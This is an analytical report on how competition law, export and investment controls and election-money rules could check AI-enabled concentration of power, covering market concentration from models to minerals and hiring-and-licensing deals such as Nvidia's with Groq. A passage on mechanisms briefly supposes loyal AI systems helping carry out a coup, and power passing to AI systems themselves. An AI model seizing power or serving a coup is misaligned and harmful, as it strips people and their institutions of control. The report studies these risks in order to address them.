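# Competition law, national security and campaign-finance rules as checks on AI-enabled concentration of power

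## What concentration of power through AI means, and which laws are supposed to check it

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations hold a growing share of economic, political or coercive power, and fewer others can resist them. Advanced AI raises this concern because a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and governments depend on them for technology while also regulating them. Three bodies of law could check this concentration. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) covers agreements between rivals, abuse of dominance and mergers. National-security controls cover exports of strategic goods, foreign ownership and the suppliers that governments use. Campaign-finance and lobbying rules cover the money that companies and rich individuals spend on politics.

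### Economic, political and coercive power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Economic power is control over income, assets and the inputs that others need. A firm has market power, the kind of economic power that competition lawyers study, when it can profitably raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals. Political power is the ability to determine or influence collective decisions such as laws, budgets and appointments. Coercive power rests on force and the threat of it, through armies, police, prisons and surveillance.

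Stead and Hobbs add epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, list five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. In this report, control over information matters mostly as a route to political power.

Concentration of power is different from inequality, though the two are easy to confuse. A society can be very unequal while its courts and elections still work, and the harder problem begins when they stop working. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, combines the two, describing the risk as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that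 anyone who predicts it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case with a similar test. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use it to disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

The world is some way from that. No country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

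### How AI could concentrate power

The cost of compute is the most visible mechanism. Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. Few firms can raise such sums, and the advantage compounds because a developer with more compute can train larger models and serve more customers, whose payments buy more compute. It can also learn faster by running more experiments, which take up most of developers' compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

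A deliberately naive calculation by Epoch AI shows how quickly growth alone could concentrate AI compute. If two developers use 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, without any merger or conspiracy. Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last, because once the two developers had absorbed the spare capacity, capital spending on AI, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually to sustain it.

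Dominating the AI industry would also give firms wider power than dominating most other industries. Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI is an input to a very wide range of mental work and that developers can sell it anywhere through the cloud. A few firms could therefore control much of what he calls the world's "cognitive labor force".

AI could also replace the workers whose cooperation owners and rulers now need. This mechanism has the most serious political consequences and is the furthest from the ordinary concerns of competition law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that people steer economies and states both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the system cannot run without their work and spending. Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century,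 and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output.

In this argument, firms replace workers with cheaper AI, and competitors that hold back lose business. Income moves from wages to the owners of models and data centres. Households have less to spend, and workers can no longer put pressure on anyone by striking. Governments come to raise most of their revenue from AI companies, so officials lose a selfish reason to keep the population educated, healthy and content, though people's formal rights may survive.

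*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the end state with rentier states, which rely on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work, and cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are on average far from poor. These two monarchies suggest that a government that does not need its citizens' labour may still pay them well while giving them little political say.

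Leaders of organisations also depend on people's cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Each of those people can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Stead and Hobbs add that heads of state have always relied on officers, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Loyal AI systems would remove that dependence, and in the extreme case could carry out a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described this as a change in the exchange rate between money and labour. A billionaire today struggles to hire and coordinate a vast workforce willing to do anything, but with capable AI could make as many copies of an AI worker as the available compute allowed.

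Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that much of this power might pass to AI systems themselves, with no small group of people in charge. Laws aimed at a culprit, such as a dominant firm or a corrupt donor, would then have little to apply to.

The third mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer's models can do its researchers' work, the developer can improve those models faster, and the improved models speed up the research further. If this feedback is strong, a lead of a few months could become permanent. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought these gains were small so far but expected that to change within a few years, after which the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap did not.

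### Reasons for doubt

None of these mechanisms is certain to outweigh the forces that spread power. AI developers still face real competition. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Makers of open models, which anyone can download, have stayed a roughly constant length of time behind the frontier.

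Matching an existing AI capability takes less compute than developing it first, and Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much less. Developers with little compute can reconstruct published or rumoured methods. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Developers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is usually called distillation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the copy scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, against 71.5% for the original. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably by less than a factor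 of ten. The leading firms can also prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves. So imitation probably prevents a lasting monopoly over any given level of capability, while leaving the newest capabilities with the firms that have the most compute.

Almost everyone would lose from AI-enabled concentration of power, including most of today's elites, such as the heads of lagging AI companies, executives in other industries, legislators, judges and generals. 80,000 Hours counts this among the better grounds for optimism, but worries that these people must notice what is happening while they still have something to bargain with. Fast change, secrecy and biased AI advisers could all delay them.

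Hadshar does not expect the United States to abolish the vote. In the scenario she gave Qureshi, party insiders pick candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, the candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Nobody in the scenario has a clear moment to object. The scenario is not evidence, but it shows why the self-interest of the powerful protects a country better early on than later.

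AI may also turn out less capable than the argument requires, or the research feedback may be weak. Concentration might lower some risks, since a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Measures against one kind of concentration can increase another. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs.

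### How market power buys political power

The case for treating economic and political concentration together is that each reinforces the other. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. Money buys political power, which is then used to make more money. Market power gives a firm the means to seek political influence, because a company that will clearly still exist in ten years can make credible promises, such as a job for an official who leaves government. Zingales notes that during the financial crisis such a promise was worth more from JP Morgan than from Citigroup, which might not have survived. Market power also gives a firm the motive, because the larger its protected profits, the more it fears that politicians will take them.

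His historical example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly from the English Crown in 1600. The company used loans to the Treasury, lobbying and bribes to keep the last part of its monopoly, the tea trade, until 1833.

Zingales thinks spending on influence is a poor measure of the loop, because powerful firms often get their way without paying much. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenue was about $80 billion. Zingales may be right, but his view makes the theory hard to refute, since both high and low spending fit it.

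Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain why legal reform may fail to break such a loop. They separate de jure power, which institutions such as the franchise allocate, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. Their model has a small elite and a large body of citizens who contest control in every period:

- elite power = φE × (total spending by the elite)
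- citizens' power = φC × (total spending by citizens) + ω + η

Here φE and φC measure how effectively each side turns money into power, ω is a random term for the citizens' occasional success in organising, and η is the advantage democracy gives the citizens. The stronger side chooses the current economic rules and the next period's political regime.

In the model, the elite's small size gives each member far more reason to invest in politics than each citizen has. The elite profits from rules that hold wages down. If each worker produces A, citizens receive a share λ of income under those rules, and repression wastes a share δ of output, then each member of the elite gains (1 − λ)(1 − δ)A multiplied by the number of citizens per member of the elite, while each citizen loses (1 − λ(1 − δ))A. With a thousand citizens to each member of the elite, λ at one half and δ at one tenth, the member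 gains 450A and the citizen loses 0.55A.

When a reform raises η, the elite may respond by spending more on de facto power, and under some conditions this spending cancels the reform completely. Acemoglu and Robinson call one version of this "captured democracy", in which elections continue while economic rules favour the elite. They point to the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy through disenfranchisement, violence and limits on workers' mobility.

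If AI makes strikes and uprisings less effective, ω shrinks and the elite in the model wins more often. But that elite gains by underpaying labour, and if AI makes labour nearly worthless, the gain disappears and the contest would shift to taxes, land and compute. Two of the model's results apply to AI more easily. First, more competitive markets leave the elite with less to gain from controlling politics, which is an argument for competition law as a protection for democracy. Second, reforms in several areas at once can succeed where a single reform provokes an offsetting response.

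Half of the loop, the step from market power to lobbying, now has reasonable statistical support. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, matched US mergers from 1999 to 2017 with the lobbying and campaign contributions of the firms involved. They reason that competing firms pass part of the gain from a government favour on to customers, so a merger makes lobbying more profitable. In the simplest version of their model, with two identical firms that merge into a monopoly, an extra unit of favourable regulation is worth an eighth more to the merged firm than to the two rivals together. After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15% to 35%. The effect was stronger when the merging firms were large or in the same industry. Firms also became more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and a firm that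 had one went on to lobby in 87% of later periods.

Mergers are not random, so the study tested two rival explanations for the rise in lobbying after them. It found little sign that firms had lobbied more beforehand to get the deal approved, and no sign that merged firms faced more political risk afterwards. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker, with a rise of $4,000 to $10,000 that was not statistically significant in every test. The study also cites McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relation between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying across industries. The sums are small beside the budgets of frontier developers, and the study does not show that lobbying protected anyone's market position. To support that claim, Zingales relies mainly on cases and on a finding that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks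 that lobbied, which could also mean that better-run banks lobby more.

In AI, the loop may run through national security as much as through campaign money. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, applies Zingales's argument to the industry's inputs and finds that concentration rises upstream, from models to chips to the machines that make them. Carvalho describes a political path in which governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, the companies absorb neighbouring industries such as energy and logistics, and security concerns then draw them into partnership with the state. He presents this path as unlikely but catastrophic.

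### The three bodies of law

The table sets out the main instruments. The Sherman Act dates from 1890 and the Clayton Act from 1914; Articles 101 and 102 are part of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An export control requires a government licence to send specified goods, technology or services to certain users or countries. Investment screening is government review of foreign investments for security risks. In US election law, a contribution is money or something of value that a donor gives to a candidate or party, while an independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with a campaign.

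| Law | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What it can lead to | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements: Sherman Act section 1; EU Article 101 | An agreement between firms that restrains competition | US: Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states, private plaintiffs. EU: European Commission, national authorities and courts | A ban on the agreement, fines, damages; prison in US criminal cases | Usually years |
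| Dominance: Sherman Act section 2; EU Article 102 | US: winning or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. EU: abuse of a dominant position | As above | Changes in conduct, access for rivals, sale of a business; EU fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Often five years or more with appeals |
| Mergers: Clayton Act section 7; EU Merger Regulation | A deal that may substantially lessen competition (US) or significantly impede it (EU) | Mainly the Justice Department and FTC through the courts; the European Commission by its own decision | A block, conditions, or reversal of the deal | US: usually a 30-day first wait for large deals, then months. EU: 25 working days, then 90 more, both extendable |
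| Export controls | Sending listed items to restricted users or countries | US: mainly the Commerce Department. EU: mainly member states | Refusal of a licence, conditions, fines, prison | New rules can bind at once; US licence decisions are due within 90 days, with pauses |
| Investment screening | A foreign investment that may threaten security | US: the Committee on Foreign Investment and the President. EU: member states | Conditions, a block or a forced sale | US: 45 days, up to 45 more, then 15 for the President |
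| Election money | Contributions and independent expenditures | US: Federal Election Commission; Justice Department for crimes | Limits and bans on contributions, disclosure, fines; no limit on the amount of independent expenditures | Reports within days or months; cases can outlast the election |
| Lobbying disclosure | Paid lobbying of officials above set thresholds | US: officers of Congress refer breaches to federal prosecutors | Registration, public reports, fines; no limit on spending | Reports every quarter |

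The slowest tools in the table are those lawmakers aimed at dominant firms. An American agency that wants to break up a monopoly must persuade a court, and then usually an appeals court, while the Commerce Department can change the market for AI chips with a rule that takes effect on publication. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the industry could be quite different by the end of a five-year case. Willingness to sue has also varied. Zingales cites an average of 15.7 federal cases a year under section 2 of the Sherman Act from 1970 to 1999, and 2.8 a year from 2000 to 2014.

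No legislature wrote any of these laws to limit total power as such, though the early competition laws came closest. In a 2025 article, Cowgill and colleagues call the political side of market power the core concern of the movement behind the Sherman Act. Zingales credits the Clayton Act and the Tillman Act of 1907 with starting to limit corporate influence; the Tillman Act barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates. But the Sherman Act prohibits restraints of trade and monopolisation, and enforcers today review mergers mainly for their effect on prices and rarely for their effect on lobbying. In the United States, a firm may lawfully grow large or gain a monopoly by offering a better product.

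Election law has a similar boundary. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld contribution limits as a protection against corruption but refused to let Congress limit spending in order to equalise influence. British law does cap what parties and outside campaigners may spend at elections.

European law offers more ways to challenge concentrated power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that AI concentration is "not merely a competition issue" and lists the Charter of Fundamental Rights, data-protection law, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act among the rules that already affect it. Its test is whether the people affected can understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or obtain review. This test comes closer to measuring power itself, but the rules are in separate statutes with separate enforcers.

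A US developer could therefore outgrow its rivals by building better models, and fund unlimited independent expenditures, without breaking any law in the table if it obtained the export licences it needed, bought no competitor and took no foreign investor. National-security controls would not restrain it unless the government saw a foreign or security risk. Each decision to grant or withhold a licence also gives the executive new leverage over companies.

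## Measuring concentration at each layer of the AI industry

Competition authorities' standard measure of economic concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. It runs from near 0, where many small firms compete, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Because the HHI covers only one market at a time, an authority applying it to AI has to treat each layer of the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to applications, as at least one separate market.

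### From market definition to the entry test

An authority starts by defining the market, which is the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. The usual method is to imagine that one company owns every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to products outside the proposed market, that market is too narrow, and the authority adds those products. In AI, the size of the market depends on the customer. A company that sorts invoices can probably choose among dozens of models, while one that needs the best available coding agent may consider only three or four.

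The authority then finds each firm's share of revenue, usage or capacity, and squares the shares. Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

- HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, the combined firm has a 30% share and contributes 900 points, up from 500 for the two separately, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. A merger of firms with shares a and b always adds 2ab to the index, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

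Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines now in force, the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example easily meets the HHI test but narrowly misses the market-share test, because the merged firm has exactly 30%. The firms can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds.

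These guidelines date from 2023, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept them as the agency's framework in February 2025. The previous version, from 2010, set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the presumption now covers a merger that reduces seven equal firms to six, which would take the index to 1,837. Under the 2010 thresholds, the presumption began with mergers that reduced five equal firms to four. The agencies based the change on experience and evidence gathered since 2010, but the guidelines do not present that evidence. The European Commission is due to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

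The thresholds apply to mergers, so a firm does not break the law merely by operating in a market that scores above 1,800. A merger can still exceed the threshold in a market that currently scores below it. Cloud computing scores 1,410 on the figures below, and a merger of two providers with 14% of the market each would add 392 points, bringing the score to 1,802.

Finally, the authority asks whether new firms could enter quickly enough and on a large enough scale to undo a price rise. If they could, even a large market share gives a firm little power to raise prices. For this reason, ProMarket (2024) describes concentration as an indicator of potential harm.

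### Concentration from models to minerals

The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* is the fullest attempt to apply the index to AI, with figures as of July 2026. It draws on usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, on market trackers for cloud and chips, and on official US statistics for minerals. The study labels each figure as a direct measurement, a calculation from measurements, a modelled estimate or a proxy. Where a source groups small suppliers together, the study counts them in the market total but leaves their squared shares out of the index, so its scores are lower bounds.

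| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | 19% (largest provider) | 1,149 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models | 86% (one firm) | Not given |
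| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

For some steps, the study gives only the share held by the leading country or firms. Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, and five firms supply 90% of silicon wafers. The study doesn't score electricity for concentration, because the obstacle there is a wait of about five years to connect a new generator to the US grid.

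The study concludes that concentration rises from modest downstream to severe upstream, while regulators' scrutiny declines. This is convincing for concentration among firms, since the number of real alternatives falls from about nine in models to one in lithography, with cloud, memory and packaging in between. But several of the high concentration scores are just one firm's share squared (90² is 8,100, 93² is 8,649), so they add no information beyond the share. The same method would give AI accelerators a score of at least 7,396 (86²).

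The comparison with minerals is weaker because concentration there is measured by country rather than by firm, so a hundred competing Chinese refiners would score the same as one. The model layer is also highly concentrated when measured by country. The study puts the index for the nationality of frontier developers at 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. The 2026 figure is higher than the study's score for rare-earth mining, although it is based on only 23 models. Much of the apparent rise in concentration from models to minerals therefore disappears when both are measured by country.

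The figure for models also depends on what one counts. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, and Chinese open-weight (downloadable) models drew about 66% of its activity in July 2026. The data exclude chatbot subscribers and companies that buy directly from a developer. If two developers each took 40% of the industry's revenue, the index would be at least 3,200, regardless of usage on OpenRouter. The study's other measure, based on how many frontier models each developer released in 2025, gives about 490 but doesn't account for how many people use each model. The study calls the usage figure a proxy and a snapshot, and notes that its cloud figure uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity.

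The study's claim that antitrust cannot reach the concentrated layers is too strong. Nvidia, which dominates AI accelerators, is subject to US antitrust law, and the Dutch lithography company ASML is subject to EU competition law. In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. The study is right that a court cannot create a second lithography company or order China to refine less gallium, but courts and authorities can still punish existing firms for excluding rivals or colluding.

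The study uses an input's share of cost to distinguish the danger of higher prices from the danger of lost supply. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so the danger is losing the supply altogether. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Servers, by contrast, account for 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the study. A 10% rise in server prices would raise that cost by 6%, so the market for accelerators is a conventional competition problem as well as a security one.

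The study also compares refining with ore reserves, in effect testing whether new refiners could enter the market. Graphite's concentration score is 1,833 by reserves, 6,114 by mining and 8,649 by processing. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Existing alumina and zinc plants could yield about five times the gallium that the world now produces. Entry is therefore physically possible but commercially risky. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, and a new refinery would face the same risk.

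### Rival developers, prices and open-weight models

Entry looks much easier at the model layer. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the leading models that October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model all scored 53. The best models from these four companies were within five points of each other. Moonshot also promised to let anyone download Kimi within two weeks.

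Kimi cost $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5. A cheaper rival that performs almost as well should limit what Anthropic can charge. But if many customers keep paying double for Opus's three-point advantage, they may not regard the two models as substitutes, and a competition authority might have to define a narrower market. Only data on how customers switch when prices change, which list prices don't provide, could settle this.

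Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

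Open models lag further behind on harder tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at roughly twice Raschka's figure. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. One likely explanation is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the most pessimistic estimate, that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

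Three months is therefore at the low end of the estimates, and the lag is probably closer to eight months for demanding work. Still, the lag has stayed short for two years. According to SemiAnalysis, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Whether open models stay close behind closed ones depends on money as much as on technique. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outlook as a question of economics, and suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that gives its model away has less revenue to fund the next one, and it gets less feedback if customers run the model on their own machines.

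Much of this competition also comes from one country, so a security rule could remove it. If a government barred Chinese models, and their users on OpenRouter switched to the other providers in proportion to current shares, each remaining provider's share would almost triple. A developer with 10% would have 29%, and its contribution to the HHI would rise from 100 points to about 865. A moderately concentrated layer could therefore become highly concentrated without any mergers.

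### What market shares leave out

The HHI does not account for minority stakes, such as those cloud companies hold in developers whose models compete with their own. Suppose a firm with 30% of a market buys a passive 20% stake in a rival with 20%. The two remain separate firms, but the investor now receives a fifth of any profit the rival makes from customers the investor loses, so it has less reason to keep its own prices down. Economists sometimes use a modified index, which for a passive stake adds the size of the stake multiplied by the two market shares. Here that is 0.2 × 30 × 20, or 120 points, more than the rise the US guidelines call significant in a merger. The formula assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so it is better for deciding which stakes to examine than for proving harm.

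Market shares also measure current sales, while long compute contracts determine who can compete later. A cloud provider might have 20% of today's revenue but have reserved most of the chips and grid connections due over the next two years, leaving little for a new developer with money and a good method to buy. An authority can discover this only by examining the contracts themselves, including their length, any exclusivity and whether the buyer must pay for unused capacity.

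Unreleased models cause a similar problem at the frontier. Researchers can measure the lag of open-weight models only against products they can test. If a developer uses its best model internally for six months before selling it, open-weight models that appear three months behind are actually nine months behind. The difference matters most if that model is speeding up the developer's own research.

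Competing firms may depend on the same supplier. The index counts rival designers of AI chips as separate firms, but nearly all of them need TSMC to package their chips, so an earthquake or a blockade would stop their production at the same time. A 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for customers, especially when the input was hard to replace. A company can avoid depending on a model's developer by downloading an open-weight model, but it still depends on the makers of the chips that run it.

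Some firms operate at several layers. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models. If it had 20% of each market, the three indices would be the same as if three unrelated firms had 20% each, although Google could favour its own models when chips were scarce. This is partly why the Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* recommends regulating cloud computing as a public utility, despite that layer's moderate score. The institute campaigns against monopoly, and its proposal would need evidence that providers deny rivals access.

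The HHI's largest omission is political influence. It is calculated from market shares, so a market worth $1 billion a year can have the same score as one worth $1 trillion. Lobbying and election spending, however, depend on how much money a firm has. A developer with 15% of a vast market may therefore have more political influence than a monopolist in a small one. It may also have influence without spending money, because a ministry or an army cannot easily replace its models.

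### Findings that should prompt action

No single index can cover all of this, so different findings should alert different authorities. Proposals marked "inference" in the table follow from the evidence above but are not official tests.

| Finding | Authority | First step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merger adds more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% | US Justice Department or FTC | Presume harm and let the firms rebut it | Department of Justice |
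| One firm holds over half of a layer for two years and no entrant has won a major customer from it | Justice Department or FTC; European Commission | Examine its contracts and refusals to supply | Inference |
| A stake or long contract ties a supplier to one of several competing developers | FTC, European Commission or UK Competition and Markets Authority | Obtain the terms and review the deal | Open Markets Institute for reviewing partnerships; the trigger is inference |
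| One country supplies 90% or more of an input that buyers cannot replace | Trade and industry ministries | Guarantee purchases from a second supplier, or build a stockpile | *Artificial Intelligence* for the tools; the 90% is inference |
| Open-weight models fall a year behind on private tests, or developers keep their best models internal for over six months | Competition authorities, with government AI testers | Obtain confidential data on internal models and repeat the entry test | Inference |
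| A security rule would exclude rivals from a market | The agency writing the rule, with a competition authority | Publish the HHI with and without the rule | Inference |
| A dominant supplier spends heavily on elections or lobbying over rules for its own layer | Election and lobbying regulators | Check its disclosures and publish them together | Inference |

The numerical triggers are judgements, and another author could defend somewhat different ones. Crossing one should lead only to an inquiry. Setting a low threshold for inquiries does little harm compared with starting a case five years late.

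On the current figures, AI accelerators deserve a competition authority's attention first. One supplier has 86% of the market, the chips are a large part of developers' costs, and US courts have jurisdiction over the supplier. Rare-earth processing, graphite and gallium already meet the test for trade and industry ministries. The model layer does not meet the test for falling behind, but the eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks is close enough to a year that an authority should measure it regularly, using tests that developers have not seen.

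## Reviewing mergers, partnerships and hiring deals

Merger review lets a competition authority act before market power builds up, rather than bringing a case once a firm is dominant. The authority considers whether the companies must notify it of the deal, whether the deal gives one company control or influence over the other, what harm to competition would follow, and whether to clear, alter or block the deal. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for companies that buy other companies. Many large AI deals instead consist of minority stakes, computing contracts, licences and job offers, so they can fall outside the rules without anyone assessing whether they harm competition.

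### Notification and the hiring-and-licensing deal

In the United States, a company must generally notify the Justice Department and the FTC before it acquires voting shares or assets worth more than a threshold that rises most years and is now a little over $130 million. The companies then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies have concerns, they issue a "second request", a large demand for documents that normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. The EU's thresholds are based on turnover, so a start-up with a valuable model and few sales can fall below them. In the UK, notification is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open an inquiry on its own initiative.

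US agencies can sue over any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, even if it did not require notification, and they can do so years after it closes. By then, though, the buyer has usually absorbed the staff and technology, so a court has little left to separate.

In a hiring-and-licensing deal, a firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Such deals usually need no US notification, because a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license the technology to others and employees are free to change jobs. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes three from 2024. Inflection's chief executive left to run Microsoft's AI division, Adept's left to lead an AI unit at Amazon, and Character.AI's became one of three people leading Google's work on its Gemini models.

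Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, is far larger. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports say about $20 billion. Groq's last valuation was $7 billion, according to *规避反垄断审查？* (许), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia therefore paid 2.4 to 2.9 times that valuation for staff and for a licence that its competitors could in theory also buy. That looks more like the price of a takeover than a licence fee, although Nvidia may have valued the engineers very highly.

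*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid review. Under US rules, the agencies must disregard any device companies use for that purpose and judge the substance of the transaction. Proving that Nvidia had this purpose will be hard, because Groq still exists and can license its designs to others. Stanciuc notes that Groq may nevertheless be unable to compete as it did. Officials have reached no conclusion and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

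The likely penalty is also small. The department could seek fines but probably won't try to unwind the deal. The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $53,000 a day, so a year's violation would cost about $19 million, or about 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid.

The inquiry did not stop Nvidia from making another such deal. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, which develops coding models, and to hire 109 of Poolside's staff, according to Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026). Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor a purchase made to get its staff, and its three founders are staying. 信報's *輝達付60億美元取得Poolside AI模型授權 吸納對方員工* counts it as Nvidia's third deal of this form.

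European authorities have been more willing to look at the substance of these deals. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, was a merger it could review, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's competition authority also considered it a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency had begun examining whether companies design such deals to avoid scrutiny. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have asked both agencies to investigate several of them, including Groq's. The matter is politically awkward because, as 许 reports, Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

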